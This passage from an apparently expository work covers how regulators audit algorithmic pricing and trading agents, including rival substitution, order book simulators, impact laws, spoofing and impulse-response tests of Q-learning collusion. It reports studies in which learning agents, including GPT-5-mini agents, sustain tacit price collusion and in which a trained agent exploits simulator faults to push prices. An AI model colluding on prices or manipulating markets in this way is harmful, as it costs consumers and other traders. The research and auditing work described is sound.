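Scripted rivals have the opposite strengths. Everybody can read the rule, and the auditor knows exactly what the rival would do after any price. Scripts therefore help the auditor find out what rule the agent follows, for example by showing how it treats a rival that punishes every price cut. But the resulting price level is a reasonable estimate of the field price only if there is good reason to think the real rival followed that script. Many small sellers use simple rules such as "always charge a penny less than the cheapest competitor", and for them a script may be very accurate.

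When the authority doesn't know what the rival was like, it can run the program against a varied set of rivals and report the range of results. Suppose it assembles 60 rivals: 40 retrained with different seeds, 10 fitted to the record in different ways, and 10 scripts. The bookseller's program keeps its price near 12.50 against nine of them and drops towards the competitive price against the other 51. The auditor should then check whether those nine are also the rivals that best reproduce the other bookseller's recorded prices, including on days when prices were moving. If they are, the high price in March is a plausible outcome of this kind of pairing, and the 51 low results are a weak defence.

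If the program behaves the same way against all 60 rivals, then probably fewer than about 5 per cent of such rivals would give a different result, by the same arithmetic as for restarts. But this estimate covers only rivals drawn in the same way. If all 40 retrained rivals have the wrong costs, adding 40 more like them won't help. The auditor should vary whatever is unknown about the real rival, such as its costs and learning method. The auditor should also fix the list of rivals before seeing any results, so that neither side can add or drop any afterwards.

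The program's first reply to a changed rival price comes entirely from its own policy, whichever substitute for the rival the auditor uses. Later prices depend more on the choice of substitute with every period, so a report should give the first reply separately.

### Collusion that survives a change of rival

The rematching experiments might suggest that programs can collude only with the partners they trained with. Luo and colleagues tested this by letting sellers choose how to compete. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and sorted the resulting 1,000 policies by how well each did with its training partner and against a rival that makes its most profitable reply.

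Some policies colluded with their partners but did badly against a rival that tried to exploit them. Always-cooperate has this weakness in the two-price game. Other policies did well in both tests. Tit-for-tat does too, because a rival earns the most against it by continuing to charge the high price. A third group colluded little even with their partners.

Each seller then chose a type of policy and a learning rate, which sets how fast the agent changes its policy during play. The researchers randomly drew a policy of the chosen type for each seller, excluding pairs that had trained together. The two agents played 10,000 rounds, roughly three months for a seller that changes its price every 15 minutes. The researchers looked for equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither seller could gain by switching alone.

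In one equilibrium, both sellers choose colluding policies that learn quickly but are easily exploited, and the profit index reaches about 0.70. In another, the sellers randomise between these policies and more robust colluding ones, and the index is about 0.50. So strangers can collude within a few months even when each seller could choose a more competitive program.

But most of this collusion has to form again in the market. When Luo and colleagues paired independently trained policies without letting them adapt, most earned less than the competitive profit over the first 100 rounds, which agrees with the other rematching experiments. An auditor who freezes both agents and runs them for a week would miss collusion that takes two months to develop.

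The result also depends on the sellers' options, how long they play and their costs. When sellers could choose from a finer list of learning rates, the equilibrium index was around 0.40. With only 3,000 rounds, about a month, sellers in equilibrium chose robust, slow-learning policies 83 per cent of the time, and collusion declined. Collusion didn't last when one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, because the cheaper seller gained more from competing. Calvano and colleagues had found strong collusion with an even larger cost difference, but their agents trained together with identical settings.

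The learning method also matters. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with UCB, which gives extra weight to prices it has tried less often. Against opponents of every available type, the best UCB policy earned 63 per cent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit, compared with 41 per cent for Q-learning. Sellers might still avoid UCB, because a Q-learning agent that started from a random policy could exploit most of the UCB policies.

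In these experiments, pairs that had trained together colluded with little or no adaptation, while pairs that hadn't trained together usually needed time. Luo and colleagues suggest that the pattern of adaptation could help identify prior coordination. If the field record shows that two supposedly unrelated programs kept prices high from the first day they competed, the authority should ask whether they had trained together or had the same supplier. The high prices wouldn't prove prior coordination, since two programs that don't respond to their rivals could also start high.

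Luo and colleagues also tested language-model agents, limiting them to four possible prices and 50 rounds because of the cost. They gave the model a history of earlier play, and sometimes a hint about strategy, instead of training it. They concentrated on GPT-5-mini because the smaller GPT-5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price whatever its rival did.

Two versions of the GPT-5-mini agent sustained high prices in equilibrium. One had a history of playing tit-for-tat and a hint to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The other had a history of playing a robust colluding Q-learning policy and no hint. Against each other or themselves, they earned between 0.29 and 0.31 a round. The paper describes this as close to perfect collusion, but it is roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the way from the competitive profit of 0.22 to the monopoly profit of 0.34.

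The version with the tit-for-tat history could bring prices back up after a long period of competition by repeatedly trying the higher price. Whether it succeeded depended on the rival. It earned 0.31 against the version with the Q-learning history and 0.23 against one with no history. These figures are averages over 40 runs and six versions of the agent, so they are better evidence that such behaviour is possible than of how common it is.

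Two agents with no history and no hint earned only 0.23 each. The record of earlier rivals shapes these agents much as training shapes a pricing table. An auditor who restores the right model and finds the right rival, but leaves out the agent's notes from earlier negotiations, may see the agent compete in simulation even though it colluded in the field.

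## Rebuilding the market

Once the authority has both sellers' programs, or good substitutes, it still needs customers for the simulation. It can use a demand formula like the one in the 15-price market, or feed in the customers who came in March. This choice is much harder for a trading program, because the program may face thousands of anonymous traders whom no investigator could recreate one by one. But exchanges record every order, so researchers have compared recorded and simulated markets in far more detail than anyone has for bookshops.

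### The order book

A stock exchange keeps a list of waiting offers for each share, called a limit order book. A limit order names the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book until somebody agrees to that price. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, give an example book, which begins like this:

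| Shares wanted | Bid (offer to buy) | Ask (offer to sell) | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 585.33 | 585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | 585.32 | 585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | 585.10 | 586.10 | 200 |

Traders often take the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask as the current price. Here it is (585.33 + 585.94)/2 = 585.635. Suppose the agent under investigation sends a market order for 400 shares. It gets 200 at 585.94 and 200 at 585.98, which uses up both offers. The best ask is now 586.10, so the midpoint rises to (585.33 + 586.10)/2 = 585.715. Market impact is the difference an agent's orders make to the price, and here it is 8 cents so far.

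The next step depends on the kind of simulation. In market replay, everybody else's orders arrive with their recorded times, prices and sizes, and only the agent under test makes new decisions. If the next recorded order is an offer to sell 200 shares at 585.94, the midpoint immediately returns to 585.635. A real seller who had just seen somebody buy 400 shares might have asked for a higher price. In an interactive simulation, artificial traders can respond to the changed order book, but the auditor has to decide how they respond.

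### One large order in two markets

Balch and colleagues put a large order into both kinds of market. For the replay, they used an hour of recorded orders in one stock. They placed a market order for twice the number of shares available at the best price, then compared the midpoint with the midpoint in the same replay without the order. They did this at 100 different moments, once buying and once selling. The price jumped each time, then drifted back towards its recorded path. It returned completely after the sales and almost completely after the purchases.

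Their interactive market had 100 "zero-intelligence" traders. Each received a rough estimate of the share's true value, decided at random whether to buy or sell, and named a price that would give it a particular profit. The researchers ran the market 100 times with a large order and 100 times without, using paired random seeds. This time the price settled at a new level.

An auditor could therefore get opposite answers about whether a suspect's purchase at ten in the morning was still holding up the price at noon. Balch and colleagues find the new level more plausible because it fits existing models of market impact better. But it partly reflects how they designed the traders. Each trader values an additional share more when it owns fewer, so after selling to the large buyer it asks for a higher price from then on.

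The two orders also differed in size. In the interactive market, the agent took everything on offer within 1 per cent of the best price. In the book above, that would mean every share on offer up to about 591.80, far more than 400 shares. The comparison shows that the two methods behave differently, but not how much they would differ for the same order.

The researchers also can't check either result against the truth. They concede that "we can never know how the market would have proceeded" without an order that somebody really placed, and they don't say that either method is better.

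When an agent trades heavily, market replay can exaggerate its impact on the price during the trading and miss the impact that remains afterwards. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) compared market replay with a neural network trained on recorded orders to generate the next order from the state of the book. The test agent bought steadily for five minutes and accounted for about 70 per cent of trading. While it was buying, the price rose further in the replay than in the generated market, because no new sellers came in to replace the offers it had used up. When it stopped, the replayed price quickly fell back to its recorded level, while the generated price settled at about two-thirds of its peak.

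### How impact should grow and fade

Although nobody can observe the impact of a single order, researchers can average over many large orders. Big investors usually split a purchase into small orders and spread them over time. The average price change by the end of such a purchase roughly follows a square-root law:

I = σ × Y × (Q/V)^β, with β about 0.5

In this formula, I is the price change, σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the number of shares bought, V is the day's trading volume, and Y is a constant of about 0.5. If the volatility is 2 per cent and an investor buys 1 per cent of the day's volume, the price rises by 0.02 × 0.5 × √0.01 = 0.1 per cent. If the investor buys four times as much, the price rises by only twice as much, to 0.2 per cent. If β were 1, buying four times as much would quadruple the rise.

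An auditor can test a simulator against this law. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, applied it to five neural networks that generate exchange messages one piece at a time, much as a language model generates text. For the chipmaker AMD's shares, they inserted 100 market orders to buy about 20 shares each, with roughly 400 generated messages between orders. They then repeated the test with sales and measured the impact as half the difference between the two price changes. For example, if the price rises by 30 cents after the purchases and falls by 10 cents after the sales, the impact is 20 cents, and the other 10 cents of the rise are drift that would have happened anyway.

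They tested every network on five shares, and all 25 combinations had a measurable impact of the wrong shape.

| | Real markets | Neural generators |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent β | About 0.5 | 0.63 to 1.21 |
| Constant Y | About 0.5 | 1.7 to about 50 |
| After the buying stops | Impact falls to about two-thirds of its peak, and later to half | No credible decay |

The largest values of Y came from a share that wasn't in the training data. But even for AMD, which was in the training data, Y was four to seventeen times the real figure. If a suspect's purchases really moved the price by 0.05 per cent, errors of that size would make the move look like 0.2 to 0.85 per cent. With four of the five networks, AMD's price had moved even further from its starting point some time after the last order. With the fifth, the price fell back a little, but it also drifted a long way when nobody was trading against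 the network, so the fall probably wasn't a recovery.

Nigmatulin and colleagues also checked whether the networks were responding to the inserted orders. In a second set of runs, they hid the orders from the network, though the orders still used up offers in the book. The peak impact was at least three times as large when the network could see the orders, and more than ten times as large in 16 of the 25 cases. So most of the impact came from the artificial market's reaction, which market replay leaves out. In market replay, the same test found no impact law for any of the five shares.

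They suspect that the networks fail because each takes only a limited stretch of recent messages as input, and the price from before the purchase drops out of it. Two of the five networks took a longer stretch, 4,000 messages, and failed in the same way. But the AMD purchase lasted about 40,000 messages, so their failure doesn't rule out the explanation.

### Adding the missing recovery

A simpler kind of simulator has the same weakness, which its designers have tried to fix. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) draw each new event at random, with probabilities that depend on the gap between the best bid and ask and on which side of the book has more shares waiting. They estimated these probabilities from two years of data on four American stocks. For Pfizer, the simulated market had about the right mix of orders, the right average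 volatility and a realistic spread of ordinary price changes, although it produced too few very large ones. But after a large purchase the price stayed at its peak, because the simulator had no memory of past trades.

The researchers added a running total of recent buying and selling:

φ = Σ G(age of trade) × (+1 for a purchase, −1 for a sale) × √(size of trade)

G(t) = (1 + t/50)^(−3/2), with t in seconds

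When φ is positive, the simulator multiplies the chance of a sale by e^(0.036φ). When φ is negative, it makes purchases more likely in the same way. If somebody buys 25 units, each the size of a typical order, φ starts at √25 = 5 and sales become about 20 per cent more likely. This increase falls to about 7 per cent after 50 seconds, when φ is 1.8, and to below half a per cent after ten minutes. The effects of a large investor's purchases add up, so the pressure to sell builds while the buying continues and pushes the price back down when it stops.

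Averaged over 500,000 simulated large orders, the price now partly recovered after the trading. Price impact also grew more slowly than the amount traded, whereas it had grown in proportion to that amount without the addition.

This is a real improvement, but the designers built in the recovery. They chose 0.036 so that the price would follow a theoretical curve as closely as possible, and they call the choice of curve illustrative. For a purchase that takes ten minutes, the curve falls to √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent, of its peak ten minutes after the buying stops. According to studies that Nigmatulin and colleagues cite, the impact of real orders would still be about two-thirds of its peak after ten to twenty minutes. When Noble and colleagues instead estimated the memory from recorded trades, it faded more slowly over the first few minutes. If an auditor uses this simulator to estimate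 how long a suspect's impact lasted, the result will therefore depend largely on the designers' choice of curve.

Noble and colleagues recommend fitting the curve to real large orders when the user has data on them. Researchers usually lack this data because public records don't show who placed each order. A financial regulator can ask trading firms for their records, so it could fit the simulator to hundreds of real purchases of the same share, each about as large as the suspect's.

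### Markets that look real

Most tests of simulated markets compare the simulated prices and orders with stylised facts, which are patterns that appear in many real markets. For example, large price changes are more common than a bell curve would predict, turbulent periods cluster together, and shares trade most heavily at the start and end of the day. These tests don't involve an extra trader.

*Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) collected these patterns and used them to compare two artificial populations. One had 100 zero-intelligence traders. The other had 50 of them, plus 24 that follow price trends, 25 that use recent orders to estimate which prices other traders will accept, and one market maker, a trader that always offers both to buy and to sell. The mixed population was closer to real data on several measures. In real markets, price changes are mostly unrelated to the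 ones just before them, and neither population reproduced this. The mixed population's trading was also quietest at the start and end of the day, when real trading is busiest.

An auditor should reject a simulator that fails such tests badly, or at least explain why the failure doesn't matter to the case. Passing them is much weaker evidence that the simulator is adequate. Coletta and colleagues distinguish "realism in isolation", when nobody new is trading, from "interactive realism", when an outside agent joins in. Market replay has perfect realism in isolation, since its orders are the real ones, but no interactive realism.

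A neural generator that produces realistic messages does not reliably produce realistic impact. Nigmatulin and colleagues ranked their simulators twice, by how closely the messages resembled real ones and by how close the impact exponent was to 0.5. The two rankings tended to agree for Google's shares, but for Microsoft's, the simulators with more realistic messages usually had less realistic impact.

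Coletta and colleagues looked for interactive flaws by testing whether trading agents could make easy money in the simulator. One agent offered to buy and sell at fixed distances from the best prices, updating its orders every five seconds. It made steady profits, which such a crude strategy should not do in a real market. Another agent exploited the fact that the simulator priced its orders relative to the current best price. If the best ask is 101 and the network generates an offer to sell one dollar above the best ask, the simulator places it at 102. But if the agent first offers a few shares at 99, the same output becomes an offer at 100. By keeping a small offer at the best ask, the agent could push the market down and profit from the fall.

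If an auditor leaves learning switched on during a rerun, the agent may learn to exploit faults in the simulator. When Coletta and colleagues trained an agent in their simulator, it learned to place large orders that pushed the price in its favour. An auditor might mistake that for a tendency to manipulate markets, when the agent had only found a fault in that simulator. A sensible precaution is to run a few naive strategies first. If they make steady profits, the artificial traders are responding unrealistically, and any profit the suspect's agent makes there is weak evidence of how it behaved in the real market.

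### Many populations, one price record

An interactive simulation has settings that the record doesn't show directly, such as how many traders follow trends and how strongly they react. Calibration adjusts these settings until the simulated market matches chosen statistics of the real one. Very different populations of simulated traders can match the same statistics.

Suppose 100 traders in one market each push the price up or down by 1 cent every minute, independently and at random. The standard deviation of the price change is √100 × 1 = 10 cents. A second market has four traders who each push the price by 5 cents in the same way, so the standard deviation is √4 × 5 = 10 cents. An auditor who calibrates a simulation to volatility can't tell these markets apart. If the auditor then removes one trader, the suspect, to see how much volatility falls, the standard deviation drops to √99 = 9.95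 cents in the first market and √3 × 5 = 8.66 cents in the second, which would make the suspect responsible for either 0.5 per cent or 13 per cent of the volatility.

Matching more statistics can help. In this example, the two distributions have different shapes, because the second market can never move more than 20 cents in a minute. But realistic models have many more settings, and some of them barely affect the statistics researchers usually match.

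For this reason, Platt and Gebbie argue in *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (2016) that reproducing stylised facts is too weak a test, and that researchers should calibrate their models to actual transactions. In *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), they calibrated a model with six adjustable settings to 2,300 one-minute prices of the mining company Anglo American. Twenty searches from random starting values ended at different settings that fitted about equally well. Even the best settings gave a kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme values occur) of between 2.4 and 3.4, compared with 1.2 in the real data.

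They found that data could narrow down settings for the mechanics of the order book, such as how often traders place and cancel orders, but settings for traders' behaviour and motives remained a problem. They acknowledge that their search method could be at fault, but think it more likely that realistic order matching hides the effect of individual behaviour on prices. This is a problem for an auditor because a claim about manipulation usually depends on how other traders behave. A regulator may be able to get around it if trading firms' records show which orders came from the same trader. It could then measure some of that behaviour directly instead of inferring it from prices.

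### What caused the flash crash?

On 6 May 2010, American share prices and the futures contracts based on them plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Researchers have since built several artificial markets that crash in a similar way.

One explanation of the crash starts with a single large seller. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) rebuilds an earlier model whose traders behave as researchers observed real traders behaving on the day of the crash. Its market makers, for instance, hold only a limited number of contracts, so they can't keep buying indefinitely. The new version gives distressed selling a larger role than the earlier model. The simulated price crashes when a distressed seller calibrated to that day's events enters the market.

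*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2014) produces crashes without any such seller. Its slow traders act at regular times, while its high-frequency traders act whenever the last price change exceeds a threshold, so a sharp move can bring in many of them at once. Each is equally likely to buy or sell, so occasionally most of them sell together by chance. The high-frequency traders also leave a wide gap between the best bid and the best ask, and the price falls across it.

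Each model shows that its mechanism could have produced a crash, but not that it produced this one. Each can also produce a crash without the other's mechanism, which is a good reason for caution. Jacob Leal and Napoletano studied the role of fast traders by varying their number, but Platt and Gebbie couldn't determine that number when they tried to calibrate the model to real prices. Fast traders may still be able to cause crashes, as they do in the model, but price data won't show whether a given market had enough of them.

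Simulations can favour one explanation over another if the two predict different things about the record. Suppose a model with a large seller and a model with fast traders each produce a crash of the right size in 30 of 100 runs. Crash size alone then gives no reason to prefer either model. But suppose the market stays turbulent for an hour afterwards in 3 of the first model's 30 crashes and 15 of the second's. If the real market also stayed turbulent for an hour, that evidence favours the second model by five to one. This comparison works only if nobody used the turbulence to calibrate the models, and it covers only the explanations that somebody has simulated. Records of who sold and when could settle the question more directly.

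Running a simulation more often doesn't show whether real traders behave like the simulated ones. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) runs an artificial Bitcoin market 500 times and looks for the causes of its crashes in the 200 observations that end shortly before each one. With so many runs, this analysis may identify quite reliably what causes crashes in the simulator, where traders switch to different settings as a run moves from one phase to the next. The same causes apply to real crashes only if real traders behave in the same way.

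### Spoofing depends on who is watching

Spoofing means placing orders without intending to carry them out, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. A spoofer who wants to sell might place a large buy order just below the best bid, wait for other traders to raise their prices, sell to them, and cancel the buy order.

Market replay can't show whether spoofing worked. The spoofer's buy order never trades, and the recorded traders can't react to it, so the price doesn't change and spoofing always appears harmless. A generative simulator can instead exaggerate the effect. Coletta and colleagues kept a buy order for 750 shares at the best bid for five minutes. The price barely moved in market replay, but in their neural simulator, waiting orders like this one moved the price more than market orders did, which they had not expected. They attribute this partly to the network relying too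 heavily on the balance between buy and sell orders in the book. An auditor using that simulator would probably overstate the harm from spoofing.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) shows how much a simulated spoofer's results depend on the other traders. Its artificial market has 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 that compare the price with their own estimate of the share's value, and 10 fast traders that predict the next price move from the order book. The spoofing agent also has an "honest" mode without the manipulative orders, for comparison. Spoofing was profitable and harmed the 10 fast traders. When the spoofing orders were smaller, those traders responded less and the spoofer earned less.

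Only about 1 per cent of this population reads the order book, and the spoofer's profit depends on how those few respond. Without them, the false orders would presumably have fooled nobody. An auditor could therefore make spoofing look profitable or pointless by changing that percentage, which describes traders' behaviour, and Platt and Gebbie found numbers of that kind the hardest to recover from prices.

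The simulation can support a conditional claim. If at least a certain number of traders were reading the order book, and they reacted at least as strongly as assumed, then orders like the suspect's would have raised the price by at least a certain amount. The auditor can then look for evidence that such traders were active on the day. The auditor can also make the comparison with the honest mode in a real case, by running the market with all the suspect's orders, then again without the ones it cancelled, and reporting the difference across several plausible populations of traders.

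### When market replay is enough

If the agent's orders are too small for other traders to notice, the recorded market is nearly the same as the one it would have faced, so an auditor is better off with real orders than artificial ones. Vyetrenko and colleagues note that researchers commonly ignore market impact when orders are small and far enough apart.

*Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (Maciejewski, 2026) gives some idea of how small an agent's share of trading must be to reasonably assume that nobody would have reacted to it. The paper tests a trading program on a full year of recorded orders for S&P 500 futures. With no delay in its orders, the program accounted for about 4.5 per cent of trading, and Maciejewski calls the assumption "mild". With a five-millisecond delay, its share rose to 6.9 per cent, and he calls the assumption "strained". These are one researcher's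 judgements about one very busy market, and the replay can't test them. They suggest that an auditor should start to worry at around 5 per cent, and perhaps sooner for a stock that trades less.

The relevant measure is the agent's share of trading while it was active. Maciejewski points out that the program's share in some short periods was far above its average. An agent might account for only 2 per cent of a day's trading but do all of it in ten minutes. A six-and-a-half-hour trading day has 39 ten-minute periods, so if total volume was spread evenly across them, the agent accounted for about 78 per cent of trading in the period when it was active.

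How long a replay remains reliable also depends on how fast others can react. In the shares that Noble and colleagues studied, a fast trader needs about 29 microseconds to receive news from the exchange and get an order back to it. About a quarter of events follow the previous one sooner than that, so they can't be responses to it. Once about 29 microseconds have passed since the agent's order, other programs could be reacting to it. As with a substitute rival, the agent's first new order is the most reliable result, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction.

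An auditor sometimes needs to see only the agent's first order. Suppose a broker's program bought shares just before a customer's large purchase, and the authority suspects it of trading on its knowledge of the customer's order. The auditor can replay the morning twice, once with the customer's order among the program's inputs and once without it. If the program buys only when it can see the order, the replays show that it traded on that knowledge, and the auditor doesn't have to simulate how anyone else would have reacted.

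For larger orders and longer periods, the auditor should run market replay alongside at least two interactive simulations in which an order's effect on the price fades at different speeds. If the suspect's orders raise the closing price in every run, the finding doesn't depend on the choice of simulator, which no data could settle. If they raise it in only one, the auditor should report that the answer depends on the simulator.

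The bookseller's case allows a similar shortcut. If 45 customers paid 12.50 for a book on 10 March, nearly all of them would presumably have paid 11.90. The shop would therefore have sold at least about 45 copies at the lower price, as long as the other seller kept its price unchanged. The sales record doesn't include people who looked at the book and left, so estimating the extra sales requires a model of demand.

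## Testing the restored agent for strategy

If the authority holds frozen copies of both booksellers' programs from 10 March and a demand formula to simulate the customers, it can cut one seller's price and see whether the other retaliates. Researchers have run this test on thousands of pairs of agents in the 15-price market.

### Forcing one price cut

The impulse-response test starts from the prices the two agents have settled on. In period 1, the experimenter overrides one agent and posts the price that would earn it the most in that period, given the rival's usual price. From period 2, both agents follow their own policies again. The experimenter records both prices until they settle, then compares the overridden agent's profits with what it would have earned without the price cut. Each period's profit counts 0.95 times as much as the previous period's, as in training.

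In the example below, both agents had settled on a price of 1.78, at which each earns 0.323 per period. The prices are invented, but they resemble the average reaction that Calvano and colleagues found.

| Period | Forced agent's price | Rival's price | Forced agent's profit | Change from 0.323 | Discounted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 0.355 | +0.032 | +0.032 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.250 | −0.073 | −0.069 |
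| 3 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.279 | −0.044 | −0.039 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.304 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0 | 0 |

The cut gains 0.032 immediately and loses about 0.12 over the next three periods, so it leaves the agent about 0.09 worse off.

Calvano and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 pairs and found that the cut lost money more than 95 per cent of the time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated it on their 1,024 pairs, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of them, by 0.303 on average. The cut lost money in 946 pairs, and in the other 78 the rival reacted too mildly to cancel the first period's gain. Prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006 pairs, after an average of 4.7 periods.

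Economists usually read these results as punishment followed by forgiveness. The rival's first reply is weak evidence for this reading by itself, because 1.54 is also the most profitable single-period reply to a price of 1.62. A smaller cut is a better test. When Calvano and colleagues forced a cut from 1.78 to only 1.74, the rival still dropped to about 1.54, below the most profitable single-period reply of about 1.58. The gap is only one step on the price list, but the price is lower, as expected if the rival were punishing the cut.

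### The case for genuine collusion

If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, prices should fall when agents can't punish or give little weight to future profit. Calvano and colleagues tested both conditions. Agents trained without any memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the coarse price list would explain. When the researchers cut the weight on next period's profit from 0.95 of this period's to 0.35, the profit index fell from above 0.80 to 0.16. The index rose a little at still lower weights, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Learning settings that produced harsher reactions also tended to produce higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

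They considered whether prices might simply return to their old level, as a spring returns to rest. But after the small cut to 1.74, both agents lowered their prices to about 1.54 before raising them again. Two agents in a punishment phase would do this, whereas a spring wouldn't first move further away. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) reaffirm in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that agents which explore at random learn "genuinely collusive strategies".

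The argument from the spring is weaker than it looks. With two pricing tables, any pair of prices can be followed by any other, so prices can easily take an indirect path back even if no agent is punishing anything.

### Forcing a price rise

A seller that punishes undercutting has no obvious reason to punish a rival that raises its price and loses customers. Yet *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price wars follow when an agent is forced to raise its price, as well as when it is forced to cut it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by forcing one agent up to the monopoly price of 1.925. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the other agent cut its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and then prices recovered as before. The most profitable way to take advantage of the rival's high price is to charge about 1.66, so the agent that cut to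 1.51 wasn't just doing that.

So the agents don't react specifically to being undercut. They could still be following a broader punishment rule, in which any departure from a prescribed pair of prices triggers a price war. Epivent and Lambin accept that such a rule can be part of an equilibrium, and Calvano and colleagues had already described their agents as punishing any move away from the settled prices. But Epivent and Lambin also found that some agents settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those too, which is harder to explain as a scheme for raising profits.

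### Comparing with random policies

Two frozen agents in the 15-price market can be in only 225 states, and each state leads to exactly one next state. Any run must therefore eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. After a forced cut, prices will always end up constant or cycle repeatedly, whether or not the agents have learned anything.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers to see how often untrained agents would return to their old prices by chance. These untrained pairs returned to exactly their old prices in 70.4 per cent of trials, compared with 99.2 per cent for trained pairs. An auditor who sees the old price return in one case therefore has little evidence that the agents have learned to resume cooperation.

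Trained pairs took about 5 periods to return, compared with about 14 for random pairs, and were more likely to return to a high price. The researchers report this comparison only for the return. They don't say how often a random agent would answer a cut with a lower price, or how often the cut would lose money. An auditor who uses random policies as a control should measure both.

In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs, all 225 states lead to the same final prices. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same proportion, 92 per cent, and took it as a sign that their agents restart cooperation whatever goes wrong. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue instead that a market that reaches the same prices from every starting point will return to them after a price cut, a price rise or an accident, so the return is no evidence that the agents are responding to any of these events.

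### A rival that would have kept cooperating

An agent that has learned that price cuts provoke retaliation should not undercut a grim-trigger rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their 2,048 agents with such a rival. Within four periods, 1,577 agents (77 per cent) had undercut their rivals and set off a permanent price war.

If the starting prices were random, grim trigger would usually treat the agent's first price as a defection and charge the competitive price from then on, just like a rival that always charges that price. The researchers therefore started both sellers at the cooperative price.

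This is good evidence that the agents learned nothing general about retaliation that they could apply to any rival. It is weaker evidence about how an agent responded to the partner it trained with, because the test also pairs it with an unfamiliar agent, and that change alone eliminates most of the high prices. An authority should give more weight to tests that keep the original pair together.

### The best plan against a frozen rival

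The impulse-response test examines one kind of deviation, in which an agent cuts its price for a single period and then goes back to its old policy. A seller might do better with a longer plan. When the rival is frozen, an auditor can compute the best possible plan exactly. If f(s) is the price the rival posts in state s, the value of the best plan from that state satisfies

V(s) = max over p of [ π(p, f(s)) + 0.95 × V(p, f(s)) ]

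Here p is the agent's own price, π is its profit for the period, and the pair (p, f(s)) is the next state. The auditor uses dynamic programming, starting with guesses for all 225 values and recomputing them from the formula until they stop changing.

A longer plan can be profitable even when a one-period price cut isn't. Suppose the rival in the worked example answers any cut by charging 1.54, but if it then sees a price of 1.50, it raises its price to 1.93, a reply left over from early in its training. If the agent alternated between 1.50 and 1.66, it would earn 0.252 when the rival charges 1.54 and 0.413 when the rival charges 1.93. Its average would be 0.333, compared with the 0.323 it earns by leaving its price unchanged.

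Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best plan for every agent against its own training partner. These plans raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average, and by 93.7 per cent in the most extreme case. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing as well as possible, and only one pair had two such agents. The researchers conclude that prices stay high because the agents have stopped trying alternatives, rather than because every alternative would lose money.

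They had trained these pairs for a fixed two million periods, whereas Calvano and colleagues had trained theirs until the policies stopped changing. For five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent.

A seller who can read the rival's whole table can make these gains. A real seller would have to discover the plan by experimenting, and would lose money in price wars along the way. The rival's reactions might therefore deter a real seller, even though they wouldn't deter one with perfect information.

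### Tables that can hold a punishment rule

A table whose only inputs are last period's prices can hold a proper punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules by hand in the same format. One charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and stops as soon as the rival raises its price again. The other keeps punishing whenever its own last price was low, so it never stops. Against a scripted rival that cut its price for five periods, the first rule punished for exactly five periods and the second punished permanently.

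The learned tables have no such clear structure. A purely competitive seller would charge more when its rival charges more. The agents' replies had an average rank correlation of only 0.18 with that pattern, and individual agents ranged from −0.70 to 0.84.

With fewer prices to choose from, agents do learn punishment rules that a person can read. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) trained 1,000 pairs of agents in a version of the market with only the competitive price and the monopoly price. In 41 per cent of runs, close to the 43 per cent in the early experiment by Calvano and colleagues, both agents ended with win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes a price cut for one round. Another 2.4 per cent ended with two grim triggers, and 3.6 per cent with two agents that always charge the competitive price. In the remaining 53 per cent, at least one agent could have done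 better with a different rule.

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) also finds that the most successful agents in a small market learn a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. The Q-learning agent in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to answer a deviation with one round at the competitive price. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning leads to punishment rules such as grim trigger. An authority therefore has to examine a particular Q-learning program before it can rule out that the program punishes price cuts.

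### Testing both sellers

*Artificial Collusion* also gives an example in which the impulse-response test is misleading. In its two-price market, each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. A seller that undercuts earns 0.368, and the seller it undercuts earns 0.118.

Suppose seller A keeps charging the high price when its rival undercuts it, but after undercutting, A charges the low price for one more round before returning to the high one. Seller B responds to a cut by charging the low price for one round. If the auditor forces A to cut, A earns 0.368 in the first round and 0.223 in the second, when both sellers charge the low price. With discounting, A earns 0.580 over the two rounds instead of the 0.658 it would have earned without the cut. The auditor therefore sees B's reaction make the cut unprofitable, and then sees both sellers return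 to the high price.

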